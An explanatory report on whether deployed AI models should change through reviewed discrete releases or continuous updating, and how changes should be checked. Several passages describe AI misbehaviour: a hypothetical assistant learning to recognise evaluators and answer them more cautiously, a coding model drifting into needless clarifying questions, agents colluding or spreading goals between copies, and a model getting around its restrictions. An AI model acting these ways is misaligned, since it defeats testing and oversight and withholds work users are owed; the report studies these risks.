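# Discrete releases or continuous updating: how advanced AI systems should change after deployment, and who should review the changes

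## How deployed AI systems change: releases, updates and learning in use

Companies keep changing their artificial intelligence (AI) systems after the public starts using them. They fix faults, add knowledge of recent events, alter what a system will and won't answer, and replace older models with stronger ones. For most of the history of commercial AI, the models themselves have changed through discrete releases, in which a developer trains a model, tests it, deploys it and leaves it unchanged until a successor is ready. The alternative is continuous updating, in which a system changes so often, or so automatically, that the changes no longer arrive as separate releases. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about which approach suits advanced systems, who should check changes, and whether the check should come before a change takes effect.

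### Weights, training and use

This report is mainly about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and similar products, and the software that surrounds them. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that the weights start out random and that training gradually adjusts them until the network produces useful output. The long first stage of training uses enormous amounts of text. In later, shorter stages, developers use people's ratings of answers, among other signals, to shape how the model behaves.

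After training, the developer copies the finished weights to its servers and uses the same weights to answer every user. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, though the company may keep the conversation and train a later model on it.

In *Context Scaling*, Qiu (2026) represents a model's behaviour as Pθ(d | c), the probability that a model with weights θ produces a decision d (a word, an answer, an action) given a context c. The context is everything the model receives at that moment, such as the question, the conversation so far and any documents or instructions that the developer's software adds. Someone can therefore change the model's behaviour by altering θ, which usually requires training, or by altering c, which requires only different input.

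### Why most deployed models have had fixed weights

The oldest obstacle to changing a model's weights during use is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when a developer trains it on something new. Researchers described it in 1989, in networks much smaller than today's. It happens because a network stores many facts in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new fact disturbs the others.

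In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how badly a language model still forgets earlier facts as it learns new ones. They invented facts, including one about "Zorvathine", a metal that melts in the cold, and trained a small open model on twenty of them in turn, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model then answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. A follow-up experiment found that whether the model retained an old fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones. After ten further facts, accuracy on the old one was 8 to 9% if the later training was repetitive and 44 to 48% if it was varied. How they had taught the old fact itself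 made no clear difference.

The old facts were not completely lost. When the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still kept a median of 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the fact's wording. The models were small, the facts were strange and mostly contradicted ordinary knowledge, and a commercial developer would not teach its model one sentence at a time. Even so, 46% after twenty lessons is far too low for a product.

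Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material in with the new. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught a model six tasks in sequence and found that replaying a sample of the earlier material raised retention of the first task from 19.3% to 84.8%. However, replay can limit how much a model learns from new material. In a six-task run, a larger model retained at least 94% of what it had first learned of every earlier task, but its recall of newly taught material fell from 0.761 to 0.376 as the run progressed.

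Testing is the next reason, and Liu and colleagues think it matters more than computing cost. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, a red-team review (in which people attack the model to find its faults), integration tests by the businesses that build on it, and sometimes an outside body's approval. All of these apply to one exact file. If the operator changes the weights, the file is different and they must redo all of this work. Liu and colleagues' technique writes new facts into the rounding gaps of a compressed model, so that the operator can recover the original file bit for bit. But the updated model still behaves differently from the one that passed the tests, and they do not claim that the old results carry over to it.

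Learning in use is also difficult when one model serves many people. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), describes training as a one-time cost spread over billions of user sessions, which works because everyone shares the same weights. If those weights were updated after each conversation, what the model learned from one person would affect everyone. Transformer points out that hostile users could then easily teach a model to be racist, and that well-meaning users, given enough updates, would probably erode its original training.

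### The release cycle

When a model's weights stay fixed during use, developers have to improve it by producing new versions, which they do in a fairly standard cycle.

Developers begin work on a new version by gathering new text, expert examples, ratings and records of where the present version failed. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (2026) notes that a single failure can become a regression test, a corrected instruction or a piece of training data. The developers then train a candidate model, either by continuing from the existing weights or by starting again with a better training recipe.

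Evaluators then test the model, currently with a combination of benchmarks, long conversations, trials of the model as an agent that carries out tasks, and red-teaming (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*). They test the version due for release and often variants without its safety training, to see what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards. They also look for regressions, meaning tasks or safeguards that worked in the old version and fail in the new one.

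If the candidate passes, a cautious developer begins with a staged rollout, giving the new version to a small share of users and widening access if nothing goes wrong. It keeps the old version available in case it needs to roll back. Many developers let customers call either a snapshot, which is a single unchanging version with its own identifier, or an alias, which is a name that stays the same while the version behind it may change. The developer monitors the new version for as long as it is in use, with automatic filters on inputs and outputs, and uses the findings to train the version that replaces it.

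Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, describe the loop in similar terms for industrial users, and add that each update should leave a record of what changed, when, why and who approved it. They also show that there is rarely just one loop. A general model is the basis for a specialised model for medicine or law, which is the basis for a version for one application, and each has its own series of versions. When the general model changes, firms that build on it must either stay on the old one, with its limits, or move to the new one and rebuild their specialised abilities.

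Automation can speed up releases while keeping them discrete. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that sits idle for a week, starts training on Monday night and produces a candidate model some hours later. The candidate must still pass the organisation's tests before it replaces the model in use. Engineers call this continuous training, which is a confusing name because each run produces an identifiable version that someone can approve or reject.

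### The core model and the system around it

A deployed AI product consists of a trained model, called the core model, and a larger system around it. That system includes written instructions that the developer places before each conversation (the system prompt), a store of memories, search and other tools, filters that block some requests or answers, and often a router that sends each request to one of several models. The developer can change any of these parts without retraining the core model.

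Changes that leave a model's weights alone can matter as much as new weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic output. According to the software developer Simon Willison, xAI later blamed text in the system prompt, including a line that described the chatbot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line did not appear in xAI's published history of system prompts. By xAI's account, the prompt could produce this output without any retraining, so a rule that required review only for new weights would have missed the change.

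Filters and routers work less visibly. A stricter filter makes an unchanged model seem more cautious. If a router starts sending easy questions to a cheaper model, people get different answers even though neither model has changed. Such a change is a silent update if users have no public version name or date to tie it to. Memory, unlike the other parts, can change without anyone at the company doing anything.

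### Four levels of learning after deployment

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by which part of the system changes with experience. They treat an answer to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is an internal state that experience may update. The levels of the classification differ in what z contains and how long it lasts.

In a frozen system, z never changes. For example, a shop might use a model to sort customer reviews into praise and complaints, sending each review as a separate request. The model processes the thousandth review the same way as the first. Businesses often use models this way.

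Every mainstream chatbot learns within a session. If a user says that a colleague's name is Catharine with two a's, the chatbot spells it correctly until the conversation ends. The correction is held in that conversation's context, so a new conversation starts without it.

With stored memory, the system writes information to a file or database outside the core model and consults it in later sessions. For example, if a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a recipe in June, the system can suggest one without nuts. This level, too, is in wide commercial use. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (Hornstein, 2026) reports that ChatGPT retains details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. Meta's Muse Wonder models have an Active Memory feature that carries information across conversations,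 according to *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

The last level is learning in the weights. The closest thing to an everyday example is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's use of the model, turns their reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights to match and releases a new version as often as every five hours. It is debatable whether this counts as continual learning in the strict sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the term for systems that adapt continuously and by themselves, and exclude new versions that a provider issues. Composer's training signal comes from use, but each update is still a separate file that Cursor decides to deploy.

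Systems closer to the strict sense are still confined to research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way. The distinction between memory and weights may also become less clear. Transformer describes Google's experimental Titans design, in which a small attached network updates its own weights during use while the core model stays frozen.

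Companies had reasons to start with memory. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of continual learning, and finds that changes to memories and instructions are arriving first because they are comparatively cheap and easy to inspect and undo. These changes may also deliver most of the benefit. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a model 109 tasks in four settings, such as a code repository and a database, and let it carry experience from one task to the next. Placing records of earlier attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and training the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. Training the weights also had a benefit that does not show up in the averages. It helped restore the habit of inspecting and checking the current task, which agents that relied on old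 records alone often skipped. The study used a single model of modest size, so the gap could be different in a larger one.

### How often, with what check, and for whom

People debating continuous updating often conflate three choices that a developer can make separately. The first is how often the system changes. The second is whether there is a review gate, a check that the changed system must pass before the change takes effect. The third is whether the system pools what it learns across all users or keeps it to one person or organisation.

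Composer changes several times a day, with a gate before each deployment. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites and looks for significant regressions. A slow schedule does not guarantee a check. The yearly cases in this table are imagined, but either could occur.

| | Checked before it takes effect | Not checked first |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily or more often** | A new Composer version that has to pass Cursor's evaluation suites | A chatbot that saves notes about a user and relies on them in the next conversation |
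| **Yearly** | A new model that goes live after months of outside testing | A new model that a company puts behind an old name overnight, with no tests |

A release gate catches only the problems its tests cover. At one stage, Composer's training rewarded good edits and penalised bad ones but did not penalise the model for code it didn't write, and the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught this through monitoring and then changed the reward. This suggests that the checks on individual versions had not been enough to stop it.

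How often a system is updated and how its updates are reviewed are separate choices, but each limits the other. Trajectory, a startup that trains its customers' models on records of product use, sends updates through the customers' own evaluations and approval procedures, according to AI Engineer. MediaPost reports that Trajectory now retrains models weekly and aims for hourly updates, or even an update at every interaction. A person can approve weekly updates but not an update after every query, so approval at that speed would have to be automatic. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider full testing after every step infeasible for systems that adapt often and separately for each user, so they propose evaluating the path a system may take as it learns.

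Pooling also affects what a reviewer can examine. Cursor uses data from many users to make each update and releases it to many users, so there is one new version to test, but a mistake in it reaches everyone. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) instead describes training inside one customer's compliance boundary, on that customer's data and working methods. A mistake introduced by this training affects only that organisation, but the developer ends up with as many versions as it has customers, and its tests of the original model don't exactly cover any of them.

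## The argument for changing core models only between reviewed releases

Much of the case for fixed releases comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report written to change how researchers pictured advanced AI. They usually pictured a single agent that learns from its own experience, rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler expected something more like a large collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, which developers would improve through ordinary research and testing. One of these services would develop new services, so the collection could become as capable as the imagined agent without any part of it rewriting itself.

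### Separating learning from performance

According to Drexler, people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. These two kinds of intelligence usually go together in humans, but a person can have one without the other. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, colleagues would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Software developers routinely separate a system's learning from its use. In reinforcement learning, for example, they train a system by rewarding good results, and the finished system then does its job without the rewards.

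A very capable system therefore doesn't have to keep changing. Each released version can be what Drexler calls "a fixed, stable software object", while a separate process does the learning. Anyone who assumes that a competent system must be learning will conclude that it must also be changeable, and so potentially unstable.

The example shows that a fixed system can be competent, but some jobs consist partly of learning. The scientist could solve a problem on a given day but would struggle to run a laboratory for a year. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche similarly compares today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

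### Pooling experience from many copies

Drexler also argues that the separate learning process would learn faster than any individual system could. The main example is self-driving cars. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. The company gathered experience from all of them, improved the software centrally and sent the new version to every car, rather than having each car learn to drive from its own journeys. N copies can collect a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one copy would need, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all of them.

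Suppose a company operates 10,000 delivery robots, and each gathers 10 hours of experience a day. Together they collect 100,000 hours in one day, which would take a single robot more than 27 years. The company can train one new version of the robots' model on all of this experience, test it, and then copy it to the whole fleet.

The fleet's 100,000 hours would be less informative in some ways than a single robot's. They all come from the same day, with the same weather and season, and can't show whether a repair lasts for a year. For common situations, though, the fleet's advantage is enormous, and a robot that learned only from its own rounds could not keep up.

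Pooling also helps with rare faults if the developer corrects them promptly. Suppose an unusual kind of doorway confuses each robot once in 10,000 days on average, and the problem occurs about once a day across the fleet. If the company sends out a fix within a day, about one robot gets stuck. If the fix has to wait thirty days for the next release, about thirty do. In this case, pooling is a reason to update frequently.

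The pooling argument therefore shows that shared learning beats individual learning, but it doesn't show that the learning should arrive in releases. As Pacchiardi and colleagues note, developers can centralise learning in memory or in weights by updating a single model for everyone. Cursor already does this with Composer. Knoche expects the first products that learn in their weights to work this way too, with the provider computing updates offline and sharing them among many users. Drexler recommended testing before release for errors that come up routinely and "ongoing updates" for rare ones, so he did not insist on a strict schedule either.

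A release does, however, give testers a version that doesn't change while they examine it, and users can keep using the old version in the meantime. The case for discrete releases depends on how valuable it is to test an unchanging version before users get it.

Review delays releases, because each one must wait for tests. Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow AI research. People may cause delay if they take part in each step, but they need not if they set the goals or watch for danger from outside. However, this argument covers basic research on methods and tools. It leaves aside applications that act on the world, many of which Drexler expects to need extensive human involvement. The argument therefore doesn't show that updates to a deployed model can be reviewed without delay.

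### Fixed functions and collusion

Drexler wanted AI systems to check one another, with some proposing plans and others criticising them. The critics might come to cooperate with the systems they are supposed to check. Drexler argues that developers can cleanly avoid collusion that depends on adapting by using fixed functions, which cannot negotiate or adjust their behaviour to suit another system's purpose. A fixed translation program, for example, takes in one text and returns another, and keeps nothing from earlier exchanges that it could use to reach an understanding with another system.

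Freezing a model's weights gives less protection than it seems to. Two models with fixed weights can favour each other from the start if their training gave them the same tendencies. They can also adapt during a long task, because messages from other agents enter their context. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes cases in which AI agents coordinated when they should have worked independently, and warns that many copies of a model can fail in the same way at once. To get the protection that Drexler describes, a developer would have to freeze the weights and also limit what the system remembers and whom it can communicate with.

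### One general model in place of many services

The AI industry has also developed differently from the one Drexler pictured. A few companies now train very large general models, called foundation models, and other firms adapt them cheaply to thousands of uses. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and give advice about a rash. Drexler predicted instead that developers would build broad abilities from specialised parts, because abilities a task doesn't need waste money. On this view, an efficient translation system would never plan a car's route.

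Using one general model for many tasks makes testing before release harder. Testers know roughly what people will ask of a translation service, but with a general model they must also look for dangerous abilities that nobody meant to include. Relying on one model also makes AI systems less useful as checks on one another, since the system proposing a change and the one reviewing it may be copies with the same blind spots.

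In other ways, shared models strengthen the case for review. A bad update to a foundation model can damage every product built on it, so a mistake does more harm than one in a narrow service. There are also few such models, so reviewing each one carefully is more practical. Drexler's basic separation also still describes how most of them work.

### Test results describe the version tested

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to make the case for testing. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known security flaws and writes secure code by default. Users get the same model that the evaluators tested as long as its weights stay fixed. But if the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct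 its suggestions, after six months they are using a model that nobody has tested.

CodeBot could change for the worse without anyone attacking it. Security researchers might discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it would become better at exploiting those flaws. Other users would object when it refused their requests, and most would have good reasons for asking. A model that learned from user satisfaction would gradually refuse less, including when users had bad reasons. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more cautiously.

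These scenarios are invented, and when the essay appeared in January 2026, its author thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Composer's drift towards asking questions instead of attempting edits is a mild real example. Whichever way a model might drift, anyone who relies on an old test report for a later set of weights needs some reason to think the relevant behaviour has stayed the same.

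Other safeguards also depend on the tested version. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers set up their monitoring for the released model, so after the model changes, a monitor may miss new kinds of failure or raise alarms about things the model now handles correctly. Accidents also become harder to investigate because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, a fault could come from the original training, from learning in use or from an interaction of the two.

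An evaluation of a model can become outdated even while the weights stay the same, because attackers discover new tricks and businesses connect old models to new tools. The essay therefore goes too far when it treats an evaluation of a fixed model as valid until the next update. Fixing the weights removes only one reason evaluations become outdated, but it makes the others easier to deal with, because when someone publishes a new attack, testers can try it on exactly the version that everyone is using.

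A second objection is that most updates are small, and it seems excessive to discard a whole safety report because a model has learned the name of a new software library. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests letting a model move a limited distance from its tested state before requiring a new evaluation. That would be a sensible compromise if someone could measure the distance in a way that tracked safety, but the Initiative acknowledges in its essay that the theory for setting such limits is immature. Knoche adds that it is already hard to guarantee that a fixed function behaves safely on every input, and that there is no clear point at which to stop checking one that rewrites itself during use.

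### The cost of testing again and again

Repeating the tests after every change may be impractical. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk with slides from February 2026, Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. Chan says the same of the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models behave well, calling it a massive and expensive part of training. Chan gives no cost figures. In one of the talk's hypothetical scenarios, though, each Fortune 500 company has its own model, and each model changes every minute. Evaluators would then face 720,000 new versions a day.

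The burden of testing is a strong argument against changing a model faster than its slowest essential test allows, but a much weaker one against weekly or daily changes to a narrow coding tool. Cursor can run automatic test suites several times a day, but no company could assemble a team of outside experts that often to probe a model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

Checks that take less work may help. Chan mentions probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity, which can perform about as well as classifiers built from language models while using a fraction of the computation. Metamorphic testing is another candidate. It checks that answers stay consistent even when the correct answer may change. For example, traffic laws may differ between 2025 and 2030, but in both years a self-driving car should obey them as well at night as by day. According to Chan, researchers have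 not yet applied these methods to models that keep learning, and they are not enough on their own even for today's fixed models.

Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. If a model keeps learning while evaluators ask it the same questions, it may learn to answer those questions well without becoming any safer, especially when the results feed back into its training. Discrete releases reduce this problem because a frozen model cannot learn from the questions it is asked, and evaluators have weeks between releases to write new ones. But a developer who uses the same benchmarks to choose among candidates for every release will also end up with models that suit those benchmarks.

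### Losing the last-mover advantage

Developers give a model its safety training near the end and then freeze the weights, so nothing later can undo that training in the weights themselves. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in Subramani, Arike and colleagues' series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), calls this the last-mover advantage. A model that learns in use loses this advantage, because its users and its work now influence it after the developer has finished.

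Continuous updating can also undo the protection that some developers create by removing dangerous material, such as details of weapons, from a model's training text. A fixed model can absorb only a limited amount of such material in a conversation, but a model that keeps learning could accumulate it over months. Subramani and colleagues point out that a hostile user could supply the material one piece at a time. This would be harder for filters to catch than material submitted through the present method of customising a model, in which the customer hands over a complete set of training examples for inspection.

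Developers could respond by repeating the safety training. Subramani and colleagues suggest giving a model a small amount of training in good character before each daily redeployment in a procedure like Cursor's. Safety training would then again be the last change made to the model before deployment, but every day's model would also be a new release. The argument therefore supports putting learning first, then safety training, then testing and then use, but it doesn't establish how long each cycle should take.

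Chan raises the possibility that a method that solved forgetting could also preserve safeguards, since losing safety training is a form of forgetting. Developers would still have to confirm that it did, because experiments have already shown that ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can weaken safeguards.

### Three routes to changed values

Subramani and colleagues describe three ways in which an agent's goals and values might change during use.

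The first risk is that the agent learns the wrong general lesson from its work. During training, a developer can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed agent learns from whatever tasks its job involves. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. An agent that learned from many such tasks might become more willing to deceive in general.

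The second route is value systematisation, a term the essay takes from the researcher Richard Ngo. It means coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Some people start with ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that only total welfare matters, which can lead them to care more about animals or, in extreme versions, to accept terrible acts. An agent might start reasoning this way when its instructions to be helpful conflict with those to be harmless, or when it faces a situation where people have no settled preferences. A model without lasting memory loses such conclusions when the session ends, whereas one that keeps learning could carry them into all its later work.

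The third route is spread between copies. If many copies of a model share a memory or a stream of weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can reach the rest. The essay draws on an argument by Alex Mallen that some goals are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal to future copies, while an agent that only wants to finish today's report does not. The routes can also combine. For example, an agent might pick up a bad habit at work, reason its way to a general principle that justifies the habit, and leave the principle in a shared memory.

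So far, the evidence for all this is mostly analogy and reasoning. Subramani and colleagues report that several other researchers disagree with them about what would lead an agent to reflect on its goals, and they acknowledge that continual learning could also make AI safer. A developer that noticed a harmful habit could make a quick, lasting correction, and monitors could also read memories stored in plain language. They worry most about updates that people cannot interpret and that are also unbounded, meaning that the agent can drift any distance from its tested version.

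For agents of that kind, they foresee a compromise in which a company lets a model learn freely inside its own offices and regularly replaces the public version with a fixed snapshot, as often as it can test new ones thoroughly. This would keep the benefits of pre-release review for customers, but would not protect the company's own staff and computers from the version that is still learning. Competition could also end the arrangement. If someone published a freely learning agent much more capable than the snapshots, commercial developers would be under pressure to release theirs too.

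### Memory and fixed weights

The second and third routes do not require any change to the weights, because an agent can write a conclusion in a file and read it again tomorrow. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a frozen core model to keep behaviour the same. In the notation Pθ(d | c), freezing a model fixes the weights θ but not the context c. If an assistant's memory includes a new note that its user is a doctor, the assistant may answer a question about drug doses that it would have refused before, with the same weights. Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that a model with memory accumulates beliefs and habits, so its values may in effect change too.

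Testing before release only partly covers this. Evaluators can fill a model's memory with invented material, but Subramani and colleagues doubt they could imitate months of real work, in which each memory results from earlier ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a new memory counts as a change that someone should review. *Mind the Gap* (2026) criticises government and industry documents that describe AI agents as learning from experience. It argues that the software only feeds stored text back into an unchanged model, and that rules based on this misunderstanding could force companies to re-certify systems that have not changed. The technical description is right, but the conclusion holds only if "the system" means the weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes an update to a maintained document store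 or a production system prompt as a system-level change event, even though the model stays the same. The second view is more useful for a user who gets a different answer. The title of *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise implies that rules covering only the model are incomplete.

Fixed weights still have a practical advantage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that if a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. Restoring an earlier snapshot would remove the pattern, but also everything useful the model had learned since. Memory is easier to repair as long as it consists of text people can read. That advantage shrinks if the memory grows too large to inspect, or if the agent can copy it elsewhere.

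Some designers therefore update memory and weights on different schedules. *Learning on the Job* (2026) keeps an agent's weights fixed and stores lessons in an external memory, partly because each weight update would need another safety evaluation. The lessons come from signals a business already has, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or an employee had to edit a draft. *RADE* (2026) suggests that a system should remember a user's preference by the next day and reflect a new company policy within a week, while keeping the abilities that testers confirmed a month earlier. It assigns the quick changes to memory and the slow ones to the weights, with a governance layer between them.

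## The argument for continuous updating

An agent that keeps its lessons in a memory file can reuse only what it wrote down. Some researchers and writers think this is too little, because much of what people learn at work can't be turned into notes. They conclude that a model with fixed weights could never do a whole job. A second, independent argument is that continuous updating may be safer, because frequent small changes may give developers and the public smaller surprises than rare large ones.

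### Skills that notes can't pass on

Users can teach a language model only by rewriting its instructions. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares this to an imagined way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. Patel thinks no child would ever learn this way, however good the notes, because learning to play means blowing, listening and adjusting.

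Patel's complaint came from spending more than a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. After Patel had rewritten several of a model's paragraphs in a session, its next suggestions were good, but it lost this sense of Patel's style when the session ended. The podcast's human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked. Patel concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

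Developers can train a model in a particular skill through reinforcement learning, but someone has to build suitable exercises first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build exercises in using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this effort would be pointless if a model that learned like a person were close, because that model could pick up such skills on the job.

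Theory also gives reason to expect notes to fall short. Knoche suggests in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that a model learning from its context probably recombines concepts it already has, whereas new weights could give it concepts it lacked. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports a similar complaint that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made in March 2026. They wrote that deployed systems depend on engineers to retrain them when conditions change, while a toddler adjusts on its own.

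Patel's saxophone example overstates the problem. Each of his students starts as a complete beginner, but a language model starts with extensive general knowledge. It is more like an experienced musician who forgets yesterday's rehearsal, and notes could help that musician a great deal. The example better fits knowledge that is specific to one workplace and hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of what a particular audience will enjoy.

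In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the podcast's tasks needed a breakthrough. Greenblatt thought some fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably have been enough. Greenblatt also thought that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do much the same. AI systems were less reliable at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but Greenblatt considered these differences of degree and expected both to shrink.

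If Patel is right, models need to learn from their work by updating their weights, but developers could still require each new version to pass a review before release. For example, a developer could train an assistant every night on the day's work and test the new version before morning.

### Whether frequent releases and notes are enough

In February 2026, three writers separately argued that existing methods might deliver most of the benefit of continuous updating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that developers already release better models every few months, so a company that had trained its own knowledge into one model's weights would have to repeat the work for each successor or keep using the older model. He expected stored skills and context to solve most of the problem, and thought this would be clear within the year.

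Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, changed his mind after using two new coding agents. When he gave one of them a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects for similar problems. It might find that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for it. A software engineer would learn the same thing over weeks on the job, and Ball struggled to see why the agent's version shouldn't count as learning.

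The economist Samuel Hammond pointed out that the working record a model keeps of a conversation already makes it behave as if its weights had changed. He expected developers to find ways to condense that record into a small change to the weights between sessions, and then to check that the updated model still matched the old one. But he saw little to gain from going further as long as better models kept arriving every few months, and stopping there would avoid the privacy problems of a model that permanently absorbs its users' data.

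Patel had already answered part of this in 2025. Coding tools summarise a session when it outgrows the context window, and Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that had taken real work because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz replied that a programmer could write the reason in a comment beside the code. Patel also worried more broadly that software is unusually easy to capture in text and that summaries would work less well elsewhere. Ball's example also comes from software, so it doesn't address that worry.

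Patel returned to the saxophone example in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In this version, each student in an infinite line leaves notes for the next, and Patel argues that no text they could write would let a later student play well at the first attempt. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a related objection to frequent releases. A company could collect successful sessions from its coding agent and train them into a new model every month. The essay calls monthly retraining "only a bandaid". It accepts that this would produce a very good programmer with better general knowledge, but argues that the model would still have no lasting record of where it was in its own work.

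Researchers have begun to build tests that could help settle this. A stronger model with fixed weights may score higher than an older one without learning anything after deployment, so *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses six subject areas with hidden patterns that a model couldn't know from its training. The model's score rises only if it uses earlier tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five series of 100 tasks, lets them write or revise a store of skills after each task, and compares their results with those of agents that did every task separately.

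*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested 11 variants of leading models in 17 configurations, grading their work against 16,125 criteria. It found that learning from experience was still a key challenge for the software that turns models into agents. This counts against Mowshowitz's expectation that notes and context would clearly be good enough by now, but it doesn't show that changing the weights would work better. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, training the weights as well added little to the benefit of keeping records of earlier attempts. So Patel may be right that notes are weak but wrong about the remedy.

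### Smaller steps and smaller surprises

In April 2023, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, argued on safety grounds that AI should have early and frequent contact with the real world during its development. One way to do this was to deploy successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during a single training run. The public would then get a series of slightly better models instead of the "infrequent major model upgrades" that OpenAI had made before.

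OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains this approach, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could only prepare for the jump and treat weaker systems with unusual caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model. The company later came to see AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use and misuse the current one, and everyone else gets time to adapt.

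However, smaller steps don't by themselves give society more time to adjust. Suppose a model's ability rises by 120 points in a year on some scale. Two releases would bring jumps of 60 points and monthly releases would bring jumps of 10, but people would have to adjust to 120 points either way. Monthly releases would give them more chances to notice trouble before it grows. For example, a bad surprise in March might lead the developer to slow down in April.

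People also need time to see a step's effects before they can learn from it. If a new kind of fraud takes six weeks to show up in complaints, a company that updates its model weekly will have released six more versions by then, and one that updates daily will have released 42. Either company would have to work out which change caused the problem while continuing to make new changes. The small-steps argument therefore favours monthly releases over yearly ones more clearly than it favours hourly updates over monthly ones. Brockman's checkpoints would also be separate versions, each of which a developer could test before deploying it.

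OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but with more conditions. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that society has to deal with each new level of ability in turn, and that society and technology change together, which takes time. He adds that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when developers will have to work with governments and one another to solve serious problems before going further.

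A case from OpenAI supports one part of the argument, that real use reveals problems that testing misses. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company let staff use a model built for very long tasks and found that the model sometimes got around its restrictions in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. But the users were a small, monitored group and OpenAI could withdraw the model, so the case is better evidence for a cautious staged rollout than for rapid updating.

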